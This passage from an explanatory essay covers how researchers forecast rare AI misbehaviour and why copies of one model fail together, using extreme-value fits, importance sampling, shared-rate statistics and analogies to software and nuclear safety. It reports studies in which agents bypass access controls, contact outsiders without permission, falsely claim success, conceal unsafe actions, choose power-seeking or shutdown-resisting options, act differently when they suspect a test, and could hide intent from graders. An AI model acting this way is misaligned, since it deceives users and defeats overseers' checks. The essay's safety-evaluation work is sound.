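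Here *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Maxima from distributions of this type follow a curve named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, so the researchers call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. They then set the share equal to 1/*n* to find the score that one query in *n* should reach, −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert that score back to a probability to get *Q*(*n*).

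In practice, every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the logarithm of *Q*(*n*) by the same factor. Suppose *Q*(100) is one in 10,000 and *Q*(1,000) is one in 1,000. Their natural logarithms are −9.21 and −6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives −5.18 and −3.89, so *Q*(10,000) is about 0.6% and *Q*(100,000) is about 2%. Even if a test of 1,000 queries produced no bad answers, its results could be used to predict that 100,000 queries would include one with about a 2% chance of producing one.

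The researchers also forecast the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of *n* queries once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

This is the previous section's formula for the probability of at least one incident, with a separate probability for each query. The probabilities for ordinary queries come from the test, and those for the rarest queries come from the fitted line. An incident can be likely overall even if each query is unlikely to cause one. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one in 50,000 chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one is 86%.

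The main experiments concerned misuse. A model wrote 100,000 requests on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and the researchers calculated how likely several Claude models were to answer each request with a particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close.

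For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores (in effect, a log-normal model), so the fit mostly reflects ordinary queries. This baseline underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that behaves worse than expected.

The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders on average. The researchers also note that the average absolute error was below 0.02, but even much smaller absolute errors can matter in a large deployment. If the forecast rate is one in 10 million and the true rate is one in 1,000, the absolute error is only about 0.001, yet a million such queries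 would produce about 1,000 bad answers instead of probably none.

A smaller set of experiments comes closer to measuring misbehavior in the sense used here. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under these instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked that option.

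The method's forecasts for the worst set of instructions were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no instructions in the test had made the bad option the likelier choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the method's error was 0.14 and the baseline's was 0.18. The method was much better than the baseline at predicting what share of instructions would make the model favor the bad option. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 11, and the baseline's by a factor of more than 10,000. But when the researchers averaged over groups of questions, the two methods had similar errors in forecasting the worst instructions.

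These results show that the extrapolation can work without a hostile user, but they don't measure how often an agent would actually seek power. The questions were artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may act differently when it isn't choosing between two written options.

The method would also fail on model B. A test of 1,000 inputs has an 82% chance of including none of the model's bad inputs, in which case every elicitation probability would be zero and there would be no trend to extend. The extrapolation works only if dangerous inputs have similar but milder versions that raise the risk a little. Developers can check whether the top scores in a test fall on a line, but they can't check whether the test missed a separate cluster of bad inputs.

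### Rare answers to the same question

Measuring elicitation probabilities takes a great many samples. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same harmful answer in many different words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to account for all of these wordings with fewer samples.

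Testing a model with one answer per request can miss harmful answers that appear over many tries. Researchers gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safety training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% of requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

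To avoid sampling each request 10,000 times, the researchers make an unsafe version of the model. They add a fixed adjustment to its internal calculations that makes it more likely to comply. The unsafe version produces harmful answers often, and they weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it:

weight = probability under the original ÷ probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all the samples estimates the original model's chance of a harmful answer. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

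The method also worked on harmless requests, where the researchers measured how often two models flattered the user or made up facts. The gain was largest for the rarest behavior. The method depends on the unsafe version giving the same kinds of bad answers as the original. If the original had a rare harmful habit that the unsafe version almost never showed, a few hundred samples would probably miss it.

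The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing their meaning, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate went from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who tests one phrasing and finds it safe has therefore learned little about the risk when another user words the same request differently.

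Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they had divided the rewrites at random, so nearly every request in the second group had a reworded version in the first. The result shows that the method can forecast the effect of new phrasings, which is easier than forecasting responses to requests on untested subjects. The experiments also covered only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. The method requires access to the weights, so outside testers couldn't use it on most commercial models.

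### Conditions for a reliable projection

Each of these forecasts extrapolates from a sample of inputs to a larger set, and it will be wrong if the larger set contains different kinds of inputs. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source and did not study what happens when the source changes. OpenAI's sample left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Usage also shifts over time. In OpenAI's data, the rate for the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during those weeks.

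Sheahan and Carroll measured the effect of a large mismatch by replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, with recent OpenAI models. The forecasts were within about a factor of three of the real ChatGPT rates on average, which is good for data that old. But the errors were about 37 times larger for six categories that the researchers linked to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. Projections from chat data to a fleet of agents are therefore likely to be off by much more than the factor of 1.5 that OpenAI reports.

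A test can also differ from real use because the model can tell that it is a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into real use and tests, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but almost all of the conventional evaluations. In the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It hid its actions slightly more often in those runs, but Lynch and colleagues consider the numbers too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

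Grading errors become more serious as the rate of misbehavior falls. Suppose a model misbehaves once in a million replies and the grader wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 10,000. A million replies will produce about 101 flags, about 100 of them false. People can read 101 replies and throw out the false alarms. Missed cases are a bigger problem, because nobody reads the replies that passed. If the grader catches half of the real incidents, the rule-of-three limit after a test of *n* replies with no flags doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

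The check after release doesn't remove this problem, because Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after. Their error of 1.5 times is the gap between two graded rates. If the graders never recognized some kind of deception, it would be missing from both rates and the forecast would still look accurate. Many of their graders rely on the model's written reasoning to tell a lie from a mistake. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld the reasoning, the average error for misbehavior categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. OpenAI warns that future models' reasoning may be harder to read, or that they may learn to hide their intent, which would make even the developer's own graders less reliable.

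The formula for aggregate risk also requires that, once the inputs are fixed, the outcome of one session has no effect on another. This condition is weaker than full independence, and it allows the probabilities to differ between sessions by any amount. It is reasonable for separate chats, where each instance samples its tokens separately and the weights stay the same. It fails when agents read one another's files or messages, because one agent's output changes the probabilities for the next.

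Even if sessions don't affect one another, they may run into the same problem at the same time. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior. If a service that many agents use goes down, they may all encounter the failure on the same day. A forecaster who sampled past sessions at random could still get the average rate right. But the incidents would be clustered, as with the shared software fault described earlier, so the formula would overstate the chance of at least one incident on a given day.

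## Why instances of one model do not fail independently

An outage can make human workers go wrong on the same day too, but instances of one model have a further reason to fail together, because they have the same weights. The argument runs as follows:

1. All instances of a model have the same weights.
2. The weights fix the model's disposition in each kind of situation.
3. The same kinds of situation recur across a deployment.
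4. Therefore the outcomes of different episodes are dependent, and misbehavior in one makes misbehavior in another more likely.

The statements about weights, dispositions and recurring situations hold up fairly well, but they don't establish the conclusion by themselves.

### Shared weights and separate draws

Instances of one model share weights by definition, although sessions of one product may run on different models. Models with different weights can also have much in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article about AI models that write, protect and attack software, lists training data, ancestor models, training procedures, tools and instructions among what two systems may share. Models from two companies may therefore fail in the same way if both learned from the same public code.

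However, the weights determine only probabilities. Each instance samples its tokens separately, so one instance's draws don't affect another's, even when both have the same input.

Whether situations recur depends on how narrowly we define them. Thousands of agents may look for a missing file in the same month, but situations that look alike to a manager may carry very different risks, as Angell and colleagues found with reworded requests.

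Suppose the manager of 10,000 instances knows the model's rate of misbehavior exactly, and each instance gets its task by a separate draw from the same stream of work. The instances then misbehave independently, even though their weights are identical. In the earlier example, the model lacks a permission in one episode out of 1,000 and misbehaves in one out of ten of those episodes. The chance that two given instances both misbehave is therefore (0.001 × 0.1)², or one in 100 million. If one of them misbehaves, the manager can infer that it lacked a permission, but learns nothing about whether the other one did.

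Dependence arises if the manager doesn't know the rate, or if many instances meet the same situation together.

### An error about the rate applies to every copy

Suppose a developer can't tell from tests whether a model misbehaves in two of every 10,000 episodes or never does, and considers the two equally likely. The average rate is then one in 10,000. The chance that two given episodes both involve misbehavior is ½ × (2/10,000)², or two in 100 million, which is twice the figure for independent episodes with the same average. If 10,000 instances each run one episode a day, they will either average two incidents a day or have none.

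The instances in this example do not influence one another, and no event affects several of them at once, so anyone who knew the true rate would treat the episodes as independent. But independence depends on what a person knows, and the manager does not know the rate. From a single incident, the manager would learn it for all 10,000 copies, so the episodes are not independent for the manager. The manager also has to decide how many investigators to hire before knowing the rate.

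OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 was about 21 times too low. The error affected all of the model's traffic, so more conversations would not have averaged it out. Uncertainty about a model's rate of misbehavior shrinks as data from its deployment accumulates, provided that its weights and the kind of work it does stay the same.

### Triggers that many instances meet at once

Even if a manager knows the exact rate of misbehavior, a shared trigger can make many instances misbehave at once. Suppose the firm's permission server breaks down on one day in 1,000, and on that day all 10,000 instances lack a permission they need. About 1,000 of them misbehave, and none do on other days. The rate is still one in 10,000 and the average is still one incident a day. But the chance that two given instances both misbehave on the same day is one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times what it would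 be if they were independent.

Clusters like this require a common event that sharply raises the chance of misbehavior, and tests of agents suggest that fairly ordinary obstacles can do so. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares runs by 16 models on tasks with and without particular hazards. Agents wrote across a boundary they should have respected in 0.5% of runs on the plain tasks and in 24.5% of runs on tasks with a boundary hazard. Other single hazards left the rate below 1%. False claims of success were common even without a hazard, appearing in 27.4% of runs, and rose to 59.3% when the hazard concerned the agent's authority. A misconfigured boundary would therefore produce a burst of forbidden writes, while false claims would occur every day and more often on some days.

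Unintended errors can have similar effects. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks, such as reading a file or fetching a web page, and then simulated a fault, such as a missing file or a denied permission. Nobody attacked the agents or asked for anything harmful. In 1,297 of 2,000 such runs (64.9%), the agent did at least one thing that a grading model rated as unsafe at medium or high severity, such as getting around access controls or contacting outsiders without permission. In half of those runs, the agent did not report this to the user.

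The type of error strongly affected what the agents did. Agents running GPT-5 went into parts of the computer outside their task in 53 of 72 runs when a file was missing, but in only 3 of 72 when a piece of software was missing.

The chance of misbehavior also depends on the tools and instructions that a developer gives a model. Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 in four agent systems, 120 times each, on a task that led to a missing web page. They recorded unauthorized contact with third parties in 65 runs with one system, 40 with another, 8 with a third and none with the fourth. The weights and the trigger were the same throughout. Differences in agent software make companies' deployments less alike, but they do little for a firm whose 10,000 instances all run in the same software.

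Every run counted in the 64.9% contained a fault, and several of the agents had full access to their machines, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. The researchers also counted risky advice and unsupported claims as unsafe behavior, and some of these may have been honest errors. But if a common fault has an effect even a tenth as strong in practice, an outage that reached 10,000 agents could lead to hundreds of incidents in one day.

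A trigger can also be in the information that agents receive. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) considers groups of agents that vote on a decision. If all the agents consult the same corrupted search index, one fault can affect every vote, and adding more voters, or voters with different weights, does not help. Engineers guard against shared faults in data storage by keeping copies on different racks and power supplies.

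### Programs from separate teams

Software engineers encountered the problem of shared difficulty long before AI agents existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program to the same specification without talking to one another. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together on only one input in a million.

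Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why this is too optimistic. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so programs that separate teams wrote will tend to fail on the same ones. Let *q*(*x*) be the chance that a program fails on input *x*. Ghanem gives a modern version of their result, which for two programs A and B is

chance that both fail = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(*q*_A, *q*_B)

Here *p*_A and *p*_B are the average failure rates. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs, and the two fail together on 0.25%, which is 100 times the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent.

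The formula also applies to two instances of one model that receive the same input. Both have the same chance of failing on any given input, so the covariance becomes the variance of *q*, which can't be negative. Copies that face the same inputs therefore fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and exactly as often only if every input is equally risky. Littlewood and Miller showed that programs written by different methods can, in principle, fail together less often than that, because inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another.

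In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

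Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. They used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a screening test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same mistake. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

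Using a different agent system did not remove the overlap. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same system, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs from different systems, 87 of 158 (55%) did. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, but the worst groups failed 419 times.

Ron and colleagues generated only one program from each combination, so their results don't show how often two runs of the same model would produce the same bug. The failures were also programming errors, with no sign of misbehavior. The experiment still shows that failures can be strongly dependent without shared weights, because all the programs were written for the same hard task.

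### Two agents on the same task

Measuring the effect of shared weights requires changing the weights while keeping the kind of task the same. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) did this with pairs of agents on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a name against a watchlist. One agent did its part and handed the work to a second agent, and a fixed program checked whether each had followed a set of rules. The study registered its hypotheses and sample sizes in advance, then ran 18,000 tasks.

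The first agent always ran a small model, Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model in 6,000 tasks, a smaller model from the same company in another 6,000, and a Google model in the rest.

| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
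| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

When the two agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. With the Google model as one of the two agents, the figure was still 79%, and joint failures were well over twice as common as they would be if the agents failed independently. Most of the dependence in this experiment therefore came from something other than shared weights. Some tasks were probably hard for any small model, and a bad result from the first agent made the second agent's job harder.

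In two smaller experiments, Bhardwaj and colleagues removed the handoff, so the agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's output. In one of these, with three agents and a majority vote, the overlap was 83% for the same model and about 64% for models from different companies. Sharing weights clearly increased the overlap, but different models still often failed together. When the models differed, whether they came from the same company had no consistent effect, contrary to one of the registered hypotheses.

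The 36.3% figure applies when copies receive the same task, as when one instance reviews another's work or thousands of branches run the same scheduled job. It is not evidence that 10,000 instances with unrelated jobs would fail together. The 14.6% figure is roughly what one would see if the two agents had worked on different tasks, each drawn separately, because their shared weights would then not link the outcomes.

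The setup also differs in other ways from a deployment with rare misbehavior. The models failed more than a third of the time, presumably often by getting a sum wrong or leaving out a required disclaimer. The researchers used a low temperature, which makes copies more alike. The replacement models differed from Mistral Small in ability, so the experiment could not fully separate the effect of different weights from the effect of different ability.

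In an additional test with a lower failure rate, the first agent ran xAI's Grok 4.5 and failed in only 1.7% of 1,901 tasks. The two agents failed together in 33 tasks, about 16 times the roughly two expected if their failures were independent. That ratio was much larger than in the main experiment. But the second agent worked from Grok's output and failed every time Grok did, so the handoff may explain the entire excess.

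Other research also finds that different models share failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer. On a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance and one is the maximum, pairs with the most similar patterns in their general writing scored 0.167, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Choosing very different models therefore roughly halved the excess agreement but did not eliminate it.

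How often models fail together may depend more on how capable they are than on which company made them. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weak models from the same company. If the same holds outside simulated markets, which nobody has yet established, using models from several companies will offer less protection against correlated errors as models improve.

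### Failures that vary from run to run

Some evidence points the other way, because agents often fail a task once and succeed at it the next time. In *New Paper*, a post about their study of agent reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe running each task five times with agents based on 14 models. Their consistency score gives a task full credit only if all its runs end the same way. Scores ranged from 30% to 75%, so many tasks must have had both successes and failures. One instance's failure therefore leaves real doubt about whether the next instance will fail too.

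Instances also vary in behavior because they receive different instructions. Only some of the instructions that Jones and colleagues tested led the model to favor answers such as seeking power. A company that gives its instances many different roles may therefore expose only some of them to a given trigger.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hot Mess of AI* that AI failures may become less consistent as tasks get harder. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into *bias*, which comes from repeating the same wrong answer, and *variance*, which comes from giving different answers each time. They call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence". A model that always answers C when the correct answer is B has an incoherence of zero, and one whose answers vary but average out to the right one has an incoherence of one.

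They measured this for Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and a family of open Qwen models, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took, partly because models reason longer on hard questions. But among attempts at the same question, longer ones were also more incoherent, with about the same accuracy. Larger Qwen models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or less coherent, though that trend was noisy.

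Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may often look like industrial accidents, and that AIs may be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Critics on the forum LessWrong dispute this. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that Hägele and colleagues give "incoherence" a technical meaning that differs from the ordinary one, then switch between the two. The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments would give the same results under an explanation unrelated to the models, so the results can't support a conclusion about the models.

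Even if the paper is right, random failures can still be dependent. In the earlier example, 1% of inputs are hard, and a program has a 50% chance of failing on each of those. About 50 of 100 instances will fail if they all receive the same hard input, and none will if they all receive the same easy one. The incoherence measurements show how much answers vary on a single question, but dependence across a deployment comes from differences between questions. In the paper's data, the questions that took the longest reasoning had lower accuracy and higher incoherence, so the erratic failures were concentrated on hard questions.

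Incoherence does change the combined effect of many failures. If 50 instances fail on the same input in 50 different ways, the damage may be scattered, and some failures may be harmless. If all 50 make the same wrong payment or disable the same safeguard, the losses add up in one place, and a check that misses one failure may miss them all.

Variance is also easier to reduce than bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is less useful for agents, because their actions are often irreversible. For example, an operator can't let 32 agents act on a live database and then average the results.

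The researchers also caution that they chose tasks with well-defined correct answers, where the training objective was not seriously wrong. The researchers expect bias to dominate as models become more capable if developers reward the wrong behavior. For instance, if a model learned in training to hide failed work, every copy would have that habit, so comparing the copies' reports would not reveal it.

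## Calculating with a shared disposition

The manager of the 10,000 instances doesn't know the model's true rate of misbehavior, and any error in the estimate applies to every copy. Including that uncertainty in the calculation can greatly change the probabilities of different numbers of incidents, even if the expected number stays the same.

### One rate for the whole deployment

Suppose the developer thinks the model is probably harmless, but sees a 1% chance of a hidden fault that would make it misbehave in 1% of its episodes. We can model the deployment in two steps. First, a single random draw sets the misbehavior rate for the whole deployment, which is 1% with probability 0.01 and zero otherwise. Then each episode independently misbehaves with a probability equal to that rate. Statisticians call this a *mixture model*.

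The chance that a given episode goes wrong is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so the expected number of incidents in 10,000 daily episodes is still one. But there is a 99% chance that the firm never has an incident, and a 1% chance that it has about 100 every day. The chance of at least one incident on the first day is 1%, compared with 63% for independent episodes at the same average rate. The chance of 80 or more incidents that day is just under 1%, compared with less than one in 10^119 for independent episodes.

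More exposure doesn't help the manager predict what will happen. If the episodes were independent, the firm would have a 99.9% chance of at least one incident within a week. With the shared rate, the chance of at least one incident is still 1% after a year, but a firm whose model had the fault would have seen about 36,500 incidents by then.

Ordinary testing would catch a fault this common if it appeared in tests as often as in use. In that case, 3,000 clean runs would reduce the probability that the model has the fault from 1% to less than one in 10^15. The example therefore makes sense only for a fault that tests miss, perhaps because its trigger occurs only in real work or because the model behaves better when it recognizes a test.

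The two-draw model applies beyond this example. Episodes are *exchangeable* if the manager considers any pattern of good and bad outcomes as likely as the same pattern in a different order. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an endless sequence of exchangeable events has the same probabilities as a two-draw model, in which chance picks one rate and the events then happen independently at that rate. The draw of the rate can represent the manager's ignorance of a rate that training has already fixed. A manager who can't tell the episodes apart therefore only has to decide how likely each possible rate is.

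Order matters in some deployments. If the developer updates the weights on Tuesday or the permission server fails on Thursday, episodes from the same day are more alike than episodes from different days, and a better statistical model would draw a new rate for each day. For a finite number of episodes, the theorem holds only approximately. It also doesn't cover cases such as exactly one incident every day, where misbehavior by one instance means the others will behave that day.

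If the average rate stays the same, uncertainty about the rate always lowers the chance of at least one incident. At a rate of one in 10,000, the firm has a 37% chance of a clean day. Cutting the rate to zero would raise that chance by 63 percentage points, while doubling the rate would lower it by only 23. If a developer considers a rate of zero and a rate of two in 10,000 equally likely, the average is still one in 10,000, but the chance of a clean day is 57%. The chance of an incident is at most 63% for any mix of rates with that average.

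### The correlation between two episodes

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes from the same deployment. If *p* is the average rate,

ρ = (chance that both go wrong − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

With the possible hidden fault, the chance that two given episodes both go wrong is 0.01 × 0.01², or one in a million. If episodes were independent, it would be one in 100 million. The correlation ρ is therefore 1/101, or about 0.0099. When the rate of misbehavior is much lower than ρ, as it is here, ρ is roughly the chance that a second episode goes wrong if the first one did.

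A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, but it applies to every pair of episodes, and 10,000 episodes form about 50 million pairs. The variance of the count, which is the square of its standard deviation, adds up a contribution of *p*(1 − *p*) from each episode and a further ρ*p*(1 − *p*) for each episode paired with each of the other *N* − 1. The total is

variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

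If ρ is zero, the bracket equals one and only the ordinary variance remains. If ρ is 1/101 and *N* is 10,000, the bracket equals 100, so the variance is 100 times as large and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 10.

| ρ | Variance of the count | Standard deviation | Effective number of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1.4 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 3.3 | 909 |
| 0.0099 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
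| 0.1 | 1,001 | 32 | 10 |

The row for 0.0001 describes the developer who considered rates of zero and two in 10,000 equally likely.

Correlations of this size are hard to notice in small groups. Hospital records from 19th-century Saxony include 6,115 families with 13 children, and researchers have counted the boys among the first 12 in each. If each child's sex were independent, with the same chance of a boy in every family, about three families would have had 12 boys or 12 girls, but ten did. The variance in the number of boys was 16% higher than independence predicts, which gives a ρ of 0.015. In a group of 10,000, the same ρ would make the variance about 150 times as large as independence predicts.

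The last column of the table gives the *effective sample size*, *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]. With ρ at 0.0099, observing 10,000 episodes from one deployment would let a researcher estimate the average rate across all deployments about as precisely as observing 100 independent episodes. A million episodes would be equivalent to only 101 independent ones, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ. More episodes do help the researcher estimate the rate of the model being observed, and 10,000 would easily show whether it had the 1% fault, but the researcher would still learn little about how the next model will behave.

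### Many possible rates

A developer will usually think that more than two rates are possible. The *beta distribution*, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, α and β, is a common way to cover the whole range from zero to one. Drawing a rate from a beta distribution and then counting incidents at that rate gives the *beta-binomial distribution*. The average rate is α/(α + β), and ρ is 1/(α + β + 1). Setting α to 0.01 and β to 99.99 therefore gives the same average as before, one in 10,000, and the same ρ, 1/101.

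The chance that all 10,000 episodes go well is a product with one factor for each episode:

(99.99/100) × (100.99/101) × (101.99/102) × …

The first factor is the chance that the first episode is clean. Each clean episode makes a low rate more likely, so it adds one to the top and bottom of the next factor. The product is 95.5%, so the chance of at least one incident is 4.5%. The table compares this with the two earlier models.

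| | Independent episodes | 1% chance of a 1% rate | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents in a day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the count | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one in a day | 63% | 1% | 4.5% |
| Average number on a day with any | 1.6 | 100 | 22 |
| Chance of 80 or more in a day | under 1 in 10^119 | 1% | 0.3% |
| Chance of at least one in a year | over 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

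The two models with a shared rate have the same average and the same ρ, but an incident in the first year is ten times as likely under one as under the other. A manager who knows only *p* and ρ can calculate the variance exactly, but not the chance of an incident or of a very bad day.

The beta-binomial also describes a different process, in which each incident directly makes further incidents more likely. If the first episode goes wrong, the chance that the second does rises from 0.01/100 to 1.01/101, whether the manager has learned something about the weights or the first instance has influenced the second. The manager therefore can't tell from a single day's counts which of these happened.

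### When clustered incidents do more harm

If each incident costs the firm $10,000, whatever else happens that day, the expected cost is $10,000 a day under all three models. Correlation doesn't change this average, but it makes a day without incidents more likely. The probability of such a day is 99% under the two-rate model, compared with 37% for independent episodes. Correlation therefore doesn't matter to a firm that cares only about its average loss, but a firm that wants to avoid incidents altogether should prefer the correlated workforce.

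The comparison changes if the firm can handle only a limited number of incidents a day. Suppose its staff can contain ten a day at $10,000 each, and every further incident costs $1 million because nobody reaches it in time. If episodes were independent, the firm would face more than ten incidents on about one day in 100 million, so the expected daily cost is still $10,000. With the shared rate, there is a 1% chance that the firm faces about 100 incidents, of which ten cost $100,000 in total and the other 90 cost $90 million. The expected cost is $901,000 a day. The beta-binomial gives about $730,000, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the rate having only two possible values.

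Harm may also grow smoothly but faster than the number of incidents, for instance if failures in different systems make one another harder to repair. If harm is proportional to the square of the number of incidents, average harm is proportional to the variance plus the square of the mean. This sum is about 2 for independent episodes and 101 for the shared rate.

For some kinds of harm, clustering is an advantage. An agent that publishes a firm's secret formula does nearly all the damage the first time, and publishing it 99 more times adds little. The expected harm then depends on the chance of at least one incident, which is 63 times as high when episodes are independent as when they come from a shared disposition. The same reasoning applies to any catastrophe that a single instance could cause.

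Clustering can also give staff a chance to step in. If the manager withdraws the model after the fifth incident, the expected number of incidents on the first day with the shared rate falls from 1 to 0.05, because a faulty model causes five incidents instead of 100. The same policy makes almost no difference when episodes are independent, because they rarely produce more than five incidents in a day. The policy works only if staff recognize the incidents as they happen. If all 10,000 instances start at nine o'clock and finish within a minute, a faulty model will cause all 100 incidents before anyone can act.

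### Common causes in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have to calculate with shared failures because a plant's safety depends on backups, and one cause can disable a pump and its backup together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a handbook for analysts who assess the risk of events at American plants. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) describes several ways to model such failures, of which the simplest is the *beta factor model*. It divides a unit's total chance of failure, *Q*, into an independent part and a part that disables every unit in the group:

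*Q* = (1 − β)*Q* + β*Q*

The beta factor, β, is the share of *Q* that comes from common causes. It has nothing to do with the beta distribution.

If a plant has two emergency generators that each fail to start one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But suppose 5% of each generator's failures come from a common cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel. Both then fail either from the common cause, with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or separately, with probability 0.0095² ≈ 0.00009. The total is 0.00059, about one in 1,700, which is nearly six times the rate for independent failures.

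A third generator would help very little. If failures were independent, it would reduce the chance of losing all power from one in 10,000 to one in a million. But because it uses the same fuel as the other two, the chance only falls from one in 1,700 to one in 2,000.

A firm has a similar problem if one instance of a model writes code and another instance reviews it, and β may be much higher than 5%. Bhardwaj and colleagues studied handoffs between agents running the same model and found that the second agent failed on 92% of the tasks where the first had failed, probably in part because it received bad work. If β were also 90% for rare misbehavior, the reviewer would catch only about one in ten cases of misbehavior by the instance that wrote the code.

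Common causes have a smaller proportional effect when failures are frequent. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a majority vote of three agents that each fail on 39% of tasks. The vote would fail on 33.8% of tasks if the agents were independent, and on about 37% with a correlation like the one they measured. The difference is small because voting among agents that fail this often helps little even when they are independent.

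Correlation can even help when a job needs every agent to succeed. For two agents, it raises the chance that both succeed and the chance that both fail by the same amount, the covariance of their outcomes. In the same experiment, both agents succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, compared with 38.1% if they had been independent. But correlation also makes one agent less useful for checking another's work, because the two tend to fail on the same tasks.

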